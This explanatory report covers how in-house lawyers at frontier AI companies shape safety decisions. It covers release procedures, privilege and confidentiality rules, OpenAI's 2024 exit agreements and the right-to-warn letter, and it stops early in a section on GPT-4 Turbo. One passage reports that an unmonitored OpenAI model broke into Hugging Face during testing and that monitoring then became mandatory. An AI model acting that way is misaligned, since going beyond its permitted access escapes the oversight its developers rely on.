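# Legal Departments Inside Frontier AI Companies and Their Influence on Safety Decisions

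## What lawyers inside an AI company do and whom they serve

A legal department is the group of lawyers a company employs to advise it, write its contracts, answer its regulators and handle its lawsuits. Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Much of the work their legal departments do, such as copyright, privacy, hiring and customer contracts, is similar to legal work at any technology company.

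Most frontier AI companies have published a safety framework, a document in which a company says which model capabilities it considers dangerous, typically including real help with making a biological weapon, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Lawyers may review these documents before publication, tell engineers which parts the law requires, write the agreements that departing researchers sign, and investigate complaints that the company broke its promises. This work can strengthen or weaken safety promises, depending largely on whom the lawyers serve and what they are allowed to tell others.

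### Kinds of counsel

The general counsel, a company's chief lawyer, heads the legal department and usually reports to the chief executive. Specialists work under the general counsel, and job advertisements are the best public evidence of how AI companies divide the work among them, though a recruit's actual work may differ from the advertised role.

Product counsel are in-house lawyers assigned to product or research teams to advise on a model or feature before its release. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI Product (Enterprise/API)* covers the services that businesses buy. This lawyer works with the engineering, safety and security teams on model launches and advises them on how to balance safety and privacy with what OpenAI has promised its customers. OpenAI's *Counsel, Product (Research)* gets involved earlier, while researchers are planning and developing a model, and reports to the company's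 lead counsel for AI research. OpenAI wants a candidate with significant copyright experience for this role, and the job description lists copyright, regulation and privacy as the main risks to watch but does not mention dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's *Research Counsel* helps coordinate model launches, advises on unreleased models, and reviews system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The same lawyer supports the parts of Anthropic's safety framework that concern biological and chemical weapons, including tests of what a model can do. Anthropic also recruits for a group called Frontier Counsel, which advises the research organisation and the team responsible for computing power. The *Safety & Security Counsel* is among the first to respond when something goes wrong, giving advice during the incident and working out whom the company has to notify. The *Product Counsel,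 Safety* has a similar role, which also covers events involving the behaviour of the AI itself.

Regulatory counsel interpret laws and deal with regulators. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US* manages the safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reports that US law requires, from start to finish. At OpenAI, the *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* turns European and British rules into instructions for product teams and designs the process for escalating problems to senior staff. OpenAI's *Counsel, AI Policy* works on bills and draft regulations.

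Litigation counsel handle lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, Litigation & Regulatory* (2026) assists with discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. That lawyer also prepares employees to testify and picks outside counsel, the law firms a company hires for lawsuits, investigations or specialist advice. Employment counsel handle the company's relations with its staff. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, Employment (AI Enablement)* advises the personnel department and manages the law firms that defend employment claims. Employment lawyers also commonly draft the contracts that staff sign when they join and leave, which may include a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. An employment lawyer can therefore affect what the public hears about safety without reviewing any models.

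An outside firm provides additional staff and some independence from the people whose conduct is in question. That independence is limited because the company chooses the firm, pays it, and decides which of its findings to publish.

In their job advertisements, these companies look for lawyers who will help the work go ahead responsibly, rather than gatekeepers. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI Product* posting seeks lawyers who can "balance risk-taking with responsible development". Anthropic wants a research lawyer who sees the aim as enabling responsible work, though it also asks for judgment about "when to hold a line". The *Associate General Counsel, Advanced AI & Privacy* listing on hotfix.jobs is similar, and describes a senior lawyer at another San Francisco laboratory who would advise on release strategy and safety research. OpenAI also offers its lawyers equity on top of salaries that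 run above $300,000 for senior posts, so they gain when the company's value rises, as its engineers do.

### From training to release

Lawyers can take part in nearly every stage of developing and releasing a model, but at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose written procedures are easiest to follow, someone else decides whether to release it.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets out the company's procedure for assessing dangerous models. Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could extract. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.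 If the evidence is thin, it can ask for more, such as laboratory studies by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, call for further testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI gives none of these powers to a lawyer in the appendix that allocates them. A product counsel who thinks that a report understates a danger can tell the team or the general counsel, who can take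 the matter to the chief executive. Under the published procedure, neither lawyer can stop a launch by withholding a signature. Lawyers still have practical influence because executives who hear that a release would break the law have a strong reason to wait.

OpenAI's procedure requires adequate safeguards during development for any model rated Critical, the most dangerous category, whether or not the company means to release it. OpenAI first gave a model that rating on 1 September 2026, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the rewrite only in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after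 the Hugging Face breach*), when it had already concluded that Astra might be at the threshold. Because "we expect to" is a forecast, nobody can hold the company to it. Companies consult lawyers on whether to use such a phrase or "we will", although the public record does not show who chose the words in this case.

Legal review also depends on what engineers believe about a model. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. A lawyer who relied on the same estimate would have had no reason to object. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which Constantin estimated requires roughly 20% more computing. In late September, OpenAI argued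 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. That would give lawyers an occasion to review a formal document in the middle of training.

Anthropic follows a different sequence. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They pass their decision, with the report and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part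 of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy's wording and checks major contracts against it, tasks that would fall to the legal department in many companies.

Lawyers have more control over what the public learns. Anthropic's research counsel reviews the system card before publication. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its published results to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic lists legal compliance first among its reasons for redaction, but it also commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and trying to explain it briefly. Readers can then at least ask about what was removed.

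Legal departments have the most control over documents that the law requires. Since California and the European Union began to regulate frontier models, OpenAI has kept a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its voluntary one. The legal department oversees every update to this second framework and determines which updates are necessary. The general counsel is among the officers who may propose changes, and legal and compliance reviews check that risk management staff follow the document. Material changes go to two boards for oversight, and OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for them within 30 days. Changes to the voluntary framework go through the Safety Advisory Group.

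The head of preparedness, who leads work on catastrophic risk, may also propose changes to the legal framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Anthropic makes a similar split, keeping its scaling policy for the risks it cares about most and meeting legal duties through separate documents. At both companies, then, lawyers are largely responsible for the binding documents, while scientists and executives are responsible for the more ambitious ones. This weakens the more ambitious documents, because the people most practised at noticing a broken obligation are not formally responsible for them.

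### Whom the lawyers serve

A lawyer owes loyalty and confidentiality to a client. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adopt with changes and enforce through professional discipline. Under Model Rule 1.13, a company lawyer's client is the company itself, acting through the people who have authority to speak for it. The chief executive is one of those people and gives instructions every day, but is not the client. The company's safety researchers and the public are not clients either.

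Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That may change what counts as the company's interest, but its lawyers still do not represent the public.

According to the official comment on Rule 1.13, decisions about policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk, are not as such in the lawyer's province." A lawyer at an AI company who finds a lawful decision reckless may argue against it, but ordinarily must accept it.

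If a lawyer knows that somebody in the company is breaking the law, or violating a legal duty to the company, in a way that is likely to cause it substantial injury, the lawyer must act in the company's best interest. Normally that means referring the matter upward, if necessary to the highest authority, usually the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation of law, the lawyer may go outside the company, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the company. Harm to outsiders matters here only if it also damages the company.

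If a chief executive releases a model against the advice of the company's safety group, Rule 1.13 does not require the lawyer to tell the board, provided that company policy gives the chief executive the final decision and no statute forbids the release. But if the company tells a regulator it completed a test that it skipped, it has probably broken the law, and the lawyer has to raise the matter with someone higher in the company. New state laws give legal force to some published frameworks, so breaking a promise made in one can be unlawful and create the same duty.

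Model Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep confidential everything that relates to a client's matter, from whatever source they learned it. Rule 1.6(b) lists exceptions, and the one most relevant to safety permits, but does not require, a lawyer to reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The comment to the rule gives the example of a client that has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may warn the authorities if people who drink the water face a present and substantial risk of grave illness. Most AI risks are hard to fit to this pattern. A lawyer who believes that a new model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of helping somebody cause mass casualties has grounds for alarm, but could hardly call the deaths reasonably certain.

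California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is stricter on both points. OpenAI generally asks its lawyers for a licence or qualification to practise there, while Anthropic accepts any American state bar. Under California's Rule 1.13, a lawyer must still report serious violations up to the board but may not reveal confidences outside the company. If the board will not act, the lawyer may have no option left but to resign. California's Rule 1.6 lets a lawyer disclose confidences to protect life only if the threat comes from a criminal act, which would exclude an accidental spill that broke no criminal law. The lawyer must first try to talk the client out of the act where that is reasonable. State statute puts the underlying duty in older language, requiring lawyers to keep a client's secrets "at every peril" to themselves. New York keeps the broader exception for death and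 bodily harm but does not separately permit lawyers to disclose confidences outside the company to protect the company itself.

A researcher who takes a safety concern to the legal department is confiding in the company's lawyers, not their own. When company lawyers interview staff in an investigation, they normally begin by warning that they represent the company, that the conversation is confidential, and that only the company can decide to reveal it. The warning is named after the Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), which also set the main limits of corporate attorney-client privilege.

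### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold from a court or an opponent confidential communications that seek or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. It is narrower than the lawyer's duty of confidentiality, which also applies outside litigation.

In *Upjohn*, a drug company's general counsel sent managers a questionnaire about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities sought the answers. The Court held that attorney-client privilege covered the answers, even those from managers not senior enough to direct the company, but it left the government free to question the same employees about what had happened.

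The same boundary applies to a safety test. Suppose an engineer tests whether a new model's safeguards stop it from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, and they fail in 8 of 100 attempts. In one case, she writes this up for the company's safety reviewers. In the other, the general counsel asks her to run the test and report back so that he can advise whether a release would be lawful. In both cases, somebody sues years later.

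| What the opponent wants | She wrote for the safety reviewers | She wrote for the general counsel, who needed it to give legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Her written report | The company must hand it over | The company can withhold it |
| The model's ordinary usage logs | The company must hand them over | The company must hand them over, even if the lawyer has a copy |
| Her sworn answer to "How often did the safeguards fail?" | She must answer | She must answer |
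| Her sworn answer to "What did you tell the general counsel?" | There was nothing to tell | She can refuse if the company claims privilege |

So the failure rate never becomes secret in the legal sense, but it does become harder to find. An opponent without the report, which gives the number on its first page, has to suspect that such a test took place, identify the engineer and ask her the right question.

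Copying a lawyer on an email is not enough to make it privileged. Federal courts ask why the communication took place, and they differ on how strong the legal purpose has to be. The federal appeals court that covers California looks for the primary purpose, while the one in Washington, D.C. accepted in 2014 that obtaining legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes. If an AI company's safety framework already requires a test before every release, an opponent can argue that the company would have run it anyway and that the lawyer's request was not the real reason. A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, and opponents can dispute the company's motive there too.

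Privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up. Showing a privileged report to one outsider usually forfeits the protection against everyone else, which makes lawyers wary of sharing safety findings with independent evaluators. Anthropic promises its external reviewers a nearly complete Risk Report but withholds what it must to comply with legal prohibitions or keep its legal rights. It gives the example of material it could no longer treat as confidential once shared, and says such redactions would be uncommon.

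The crime-fraud exception removes privilege where a client used legal advice to further a crime or fraud. It depends on the client's purpose, so it can apply even if the lawyer suspected nothing. A judge may read the disputed documents in private before ruling. The exception has become an issue in litigation over Meta's lawyers and the company's research on harm to young users.

### Strengthening, blunting and what stays hidden

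A legal department strengthens a safety commitment when its work makes the company more likely to keep it, makes outsiders more likely to know about it, or helps a board, court or regulator enforce it. Work that has the opposite effect weakens the commitment.

The parts of this test can conflict. A lawyer who changes "we will test every model" to "we aim to test our models" makes a breach much less likely, but does so by blunting the promise, since the company now commits to less. The judgment is harder when the company was never going to keep the promise as written. A narrower version that staff follow may protect people better than a broad one they ignore, and distinguishing this from blunting requires knowledge of the company's practice as well as the wording.

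Anthropic's public history of its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026) has examples of both effects. In an October 2024 revision, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, which let outsiders know how well it was keeping its word. In the same revision it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse tests. In May 2025 it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered. Previously the standard had excluded only those compromised by a foreign state. The amendment narrowed a commitment, whether or not the reason for it was good. The history does not show whether a lawyer proposed any of these changes.

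That gap is typical, and it distorts what anyone can know about company lawyers. Most known cases surfaced because somebody leaked a document, sued, or resigned and talked, which people seldom do over advice that worked. If a product counsel persuades a team to delay a launch until a safeguard is ready, the advice is confidential, the launch goes well and no court asks about it. The company could tell the story, but it would risk losing privilege over the surrounding discussions. Bad advice can stay hidden too, particularly when a case settles before discovery. A count of public cases would therefore be very weak evidence of how often lawyers help or hinder.

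Confidentiality also makes it hard to check what others say about a lawyer's advice. An executive who tells colleagues that "legal has approved this" may be reporting the advice accurately, overstating it or inventing it, and the lawyer usually can't correct the record in public. Published texts partly address this problem. Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons of most recent versions of its policy, and OpenAI has promised a log of material changes to its legal framework, with justifications. Such records show which words changed and when, but rarely who asked for the changes.

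## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The promise matters for safety because former staff are among the few outsiders who know whether a company follows its own safety rules. The case is unusually well documented because former employees gave the news site Vox hundreds of pages, some with the names of senior executives, including OpenAI's general counsel.

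### How the contracts worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, an ownership stake that often makes up most of what they expect to earn. At the time, the stake took the form of units in a holding company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant vested after one year, meaning the employee had earned it, and the rest vested in equal monthly parts over the next three years. People in the technology industry generally regard vested equity as their own property, like salary already received.

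Section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement made that ownership conditional. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, giving up legal claims over past events. Those who missed the deadline lost every unit, vested or not, and had to repay anything the units had paid out since their departure. Employers often ask for a release in exchange for severance pay, so a new recruit who noticed this condition might have thought little of it. The section required a release only of claims up to the day of departure, not later ones. But it also let OpenAI decide the form and content of the release, and the document OpenAI drafted went much further.

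The separation letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned repeated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. The release came separately and became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. In paragraph 1, OpenAI offered the employee only their already vested units in return.

Paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, barred the employee from making derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, investors and lawyers. The clause had no end date and no exception for criticism that was true or that concerned safety. It did exempt rights that employees cannot legally waive, such as discussing working conditions with colleagues, and compliance with orders from courts and government agencies.

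Paragraph 10 made the terms secret. Employees could show them only to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and were liable if any of those people disclosed them. Former employees therefore could not explain their silence, and people deciding whether to join or stay could not learn from them what leaving involved. If OpenAI proved a breach of either promise, paragraph 11 entitled it to take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees. Disputes went to a private arbitrator in San Francisco.

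Those who kept their units still needed OpenAI's help to sell them. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so holders sell them mainly in tender offers, occasional rounds in which the company lets approved buyers purchase equity. Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity, choose who could sell, how much and at what price. Under section 7.8(g), the company could also buy out a former employee at any time for fair market value. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, quotes CNBC's report that staff had to declare a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities whenever they received units. Some asked whether OpenAI could therefore take their stake for nothing. OpenAI answered that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

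Section 7.5(d) allowed the company to cancel a holder's vested units if it removed the holder on one of the listed grounds. This power was narrower than the one Vox described, which covered the equity of anyone OpenAI dismissed. But one ground was a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company, which OpenAI could have argued covered a prominent critic.

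### What a departing employee stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. In a forum thread started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that he had given up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

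The two figures imply a total net worth of about $2 million ($1.7 million divided by 0.85), including $0.3 million outside OpenAI. TIME puts the equity at about $2 million, which would make the total about $2.35 million. A colleague with a $3.4 million grant would have had $1.7 million in vested equity after two years, the same as Kokotajlo, because a quarter vests after the first year and another quarter during the second.

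| Choice on leaving | What the family has | Freedom to criticise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | $2 million, including units it may sell in tender offers | None |
| Sign, then criticise, and OpenAI proves a breach | $0.3 million, less damages and legal fees | Lost in the contract, used anyway |
| Refuse, and OpenAI cancels the units after 60 days | $0.3 million | Yes, but without revealing confidential information |
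| Refuse, and OpenAI keeps the units on its books but bars their sale | $2 million on paper, $0.3 million to spend | Yes, but without revealing confidential information |

In every row of the table, OpenAI pays no more than it already owed. The threat therefore differs from an ordinary severance deal, in which a company pays a departing employee new money to stay silent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company offered him close to $1 million in soon-to-vest equity if he signed the exit papers. He also refused, but he was turning down an offer, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose equity he had already earned.

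Employees who signed the agreement still depended on OpenAI for chances to sell their equity after they left. CNBC (2024) reported that in at least two tender offers, former staff could sell up to $2 million of equity and current staff up to $10 million. OpenAI held three rounds between mid-2021 and March 2024, or roughly one a year. Someone with $8 million in vested units could have sold them all in one round while still employed, but would have needed about four years after leaving. Breaking the agreement during those years would have put the unsold units at risk.

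### From the first report to the reversal

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the agreements in Vox on 17 May. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who together led its work on controlling very advanced AI, had just resigned, and many people wondered why former staff said so little. After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy. When she asked about this, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

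Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the provision on cancelling equity should never have appeared in any document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He also said a team had been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month.

Jason Kwon gave staff a fuller account in a message that Vox obtained. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and he accepted the blame for how long it had lasted. The separation letter names him as general counsel, although Vox was by then describing him as chief strategy officer.

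On 22 May Vox published the documents, which included the names of OpenAI executives. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the separation letter, as had Kwon on behalf of OpenAI GP, the entity that managed the holding company and controlled the units. The release was in the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, once for its manager and twice for its members.

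Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives answered employees' questions at a staff meeting that day. OpenAI then told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. On 23 May it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the departure papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees.

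The notices varied. William Saunders, a former research engineer, quoted one as saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. This is weaker than cancelling it, because an intention can change. OpenAI expressly released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the non-disparagement clause but not from the duty to keep the agreement secret. He concluded that he could not tell anyone he was free to speak, so he asked OpenAI for permission to say so, and it agreed. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a group that tests AI models, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear.

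Piper, who stayed in touch with about six former employees, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely. She believed that the mutual agreements left in force included Sutskever's and probably those of Anthropic's leaders, who had previously worked at OpenAI. If so, the exception still restricted some of the people best able to judge the company. In August OpenAI claimed to have voided the provisions for all current and former employees, which went further than its May announcement.

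Kokotajlo seems to have lost nothing in the end. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented him without charge, wrote that OpenAI had restored his equity. Fortune (2024) later noted that the company had also told staff in June that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers.

### Oversight or deliberate pressure

OpenAI's executives described the episode as an old provision that nobody had noticed. Parts of the paperwork support this account. Schlatter's agreement from the company's non-profit days contained no threat to equity, because he had none, which fits Kwon's date of 2019 for the clause linking equity to the exit agreement. The release also looks like a template edited many times. Two of its paragraphs are "intentionally left blank", and paragraph 11 sets penalties for breaking non-competition obligations "set forth in this Agreement", although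 the agreement contains none. OpenAI is not known to have cancelled anyone's vested units, and Kokotajlo said that the company accepted his refusal to sign and parted from him without a dispute.

An inherited template explains how the clause got there, but not how OpenAI used it. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks to review the documents, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and that this was true for everyone. Another asked for one extra week, and OpenAI insisted on seven days. The holding company's agreement allowed 60 days, so whoever prepared the release chose the shorter deadline.

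The strongest evidence of deliberate pressure concerns an employee who declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers in which it dropped the threat to cancel his equity but warned that anyone who did not sign the exit documents could not sell in future tender offers. Somebody at OpenAI had therefore recognised a problem with the first threat and replaced it with another that had much the same effect. The new threat was also consistent with the company's public defence, since someone barred from selling still technically owns the units. Vox could not establish who authorised the change. A lawyer probably drafted or checked it, but no public document identifies one.

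Altman's signatures show that he formally approved an agreement containing the 60-day condition thirteen months before he denied knowledge of it. Gizmodo concluded from the leaked papers that he did know, but the signatures don't prove that he read section 7.5(c), which is on page 51 of a long document of the kind that chief executives routinely sign on their lawyers' advice. His denial may also have been more about the threats to departing staff than about the wording. He is still responsible for what he signed, and he accepted that.

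Kwon's position is harder to excuse. The separation letter is short, it states the condition on vested units in ordinary English, and he signed it as the company's chief lawyer. His signature shows that the legal department had access to the wording whenever he signed one of these letters. He may still not have chosen the tactic, since a general counsel can sign many such letters without rereading them or let an assistant apply the signature. It is also not known whether Kwon's lawyers wrote the release, took it from an outside firm or advised the people who sent the emails. Attorney-client privilege would probably cover any advice they gave.

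Kwon dated the discovery to about a month before his message. That would be mid-April, around the time Kokotajlo resigned and told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical. His objection may have prompted the discovery, though no one has said so. A month is not long for lawyers to redraft a contract and decide what to do about everyone who had signed it. But OpenAI did not tell former employees about the problem in that month, and it wrote to them six days after Vox's first report. Publicity evidently sped up the reversal.

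The lawyers may also have been making a threat that OpenAI could not have enforced. A contract normally requires each side to give something of value, and letting people keep their own property arguably doesn't count. OpenAI could have replied that the units were never unconditional, because the grant and the holding company's agreement had always required a release. But they required a release of claims, which is different from a lifelong promise of silence. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Barnes later received advice that her whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Few people would have risked most of their savings to test this, so the threat could work even if a court would have rejected it.

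### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for what became known as a right to warn. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They also wanted a culture of open criticism and an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most disputed request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publicly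 disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought this last request was a serious mistake. He argued that disclosing a lab's secrets can itself be dangerous and that the letter would let safety staff do so on their own judgment. Companies had let employees talk publicly about catastrophic risk as long as they kept secrets, he said, and product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected leaks. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that, in her experience, colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Zvi supported the other three requests but thought the fourth, as written, went too far.

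Achiam's objection is strongest for the period before a company sets up a proper channel. The signatories accepted that employees should use the channel first once it existed, but they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until then. That gave companies a reason to build the channel, but it also left individual employees to decide whether to disclose secrets until they did.

The May 2024 reversal changed confidentiality obligations least. Kokotajlo gave up his equity to avoid the exit agreement, but he was still bound by the confidentiality promises he had made on joining. Barnes thought that such promises, along with the laboratories' informal power, restrained criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did. The clause mattered mainly for criticism based on public information, since confidentiality already covered the rest. Confidentiality also weakens voluntary safety commitments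 when it prevents employees from reporting breaches. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which he considered well drafted, but an employee who saw the company break it might be able to report this only to the company.

### The securities complaint and OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

Whistleblowers then complained about the contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments and bars companies from impeding people who want to report violations to it. Their letter of 1 July 2024, described in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, refers to a formal complaint. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive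 NDAs*.

Whistleblower Network News lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Secrecy terms covered agreements that broke securities law. Staff also had to waive the financial rewards Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The 2024 release supports some of these allegations better than others. Paragraph 5 allowed the employee to file charges with any state or federal agency and give information to its investigations, despite anything else in the document, so the non-disparagement clause in that version is hard to read as a ban on going to the SEC. The allegation about rewards has more support, because the same paragraph waived any monetary recovery if an agency pursued claims on the employee's behalf. OpenAI could answer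 that an SEC reward is a payment for information and not a recovery of that kind, but a departing engineer with seven days and no lawyer might easily have missed the distinction and concluded that reporting would bring no reward. The complaint also covered OpenAI's other employment agreements, which may have been stricter.

The complaint has no publicly known outcome, but it brought pressure from Congress. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency (Press Herald, 2024). The company also had an anonymous integrity hotline.

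These measures meet only some of the open letter's demands. The signatories wanted an independent organisation to have a role, which a company-run hotline does not provide, and a promise about government agencies does not protect a researcher who speaks to a journalist. In 2024 it was also unclear what a government agency could do with a report that a model was dangerous but lawful. California has since passed a law protecting some AI employees who report catastrophic risks.

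### Anthropic's agreements, and the position in 2026

Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. In mid-2024 a forum writer alleged that it had offered at least one employee a large financial incentive to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement. In July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, but that even this limited use conflicted with its mission and it had begun removing them in June. He also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

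In the October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and to leave people free to disclose the existence of any non-disparagement clause it did offer. These promises addressed both the ban on criticism and the secrecy around it, which had made OpenAI's contracts so effective. Because they are part of the safety framework, they also fall under the company's own procedures for policy breaches, which makes them stronger than a forum comment. The company can still restrict criticism on other subjects, and somebody has to decide which complaints count as safety concerns.

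As of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the agreement that its departing staff sign, so outsiders have to rely on these promises and on what former employees do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, warned in a widely read post that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. That he spoke out suggests that neither company's terms silenced him, but Axios did not report what he had signed, and he had no vested Anthropic equity to lose.

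New recruits at OpenAI now start vesting equity sooner. In December 2025 the company dropped its rule that staff had to work six months before any equity vested, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). New employees therefore have less reason to stay quiet until a vesting date. Vested equity can still be hard to sell. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) in July that his vested but locked-up equity was a huge proportion of his net worth, and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it". OpenAI still treats any transfer of its equity without its written consent as void, as it warns on its page about unauthorised equity transactions. Former staff who want to sell therefore need permission from the company they might wish to criticise, and they depend on OpenAI to keep its 2024 promise of equal treatment.

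## GPT-4 Turbo and the claim that lawyers had waived a safety review

Mira Murati testified that in 2023, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before a safety review board. She said she asked the general counsel, got a different account, and sent the model to the board. A federal jury in Oakland watched her recorded testimony in May 2026. No legal opinion on the model has become public, and it is unclear whether the lawyers ever gave one.

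### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest early investor, sells OpenAI's models and puts them into its own products, so either company could release the same model to the public. The Deployment Safety Board was their joint body for reviewing models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversees the whole company and briefly fired Altman in November 2023.

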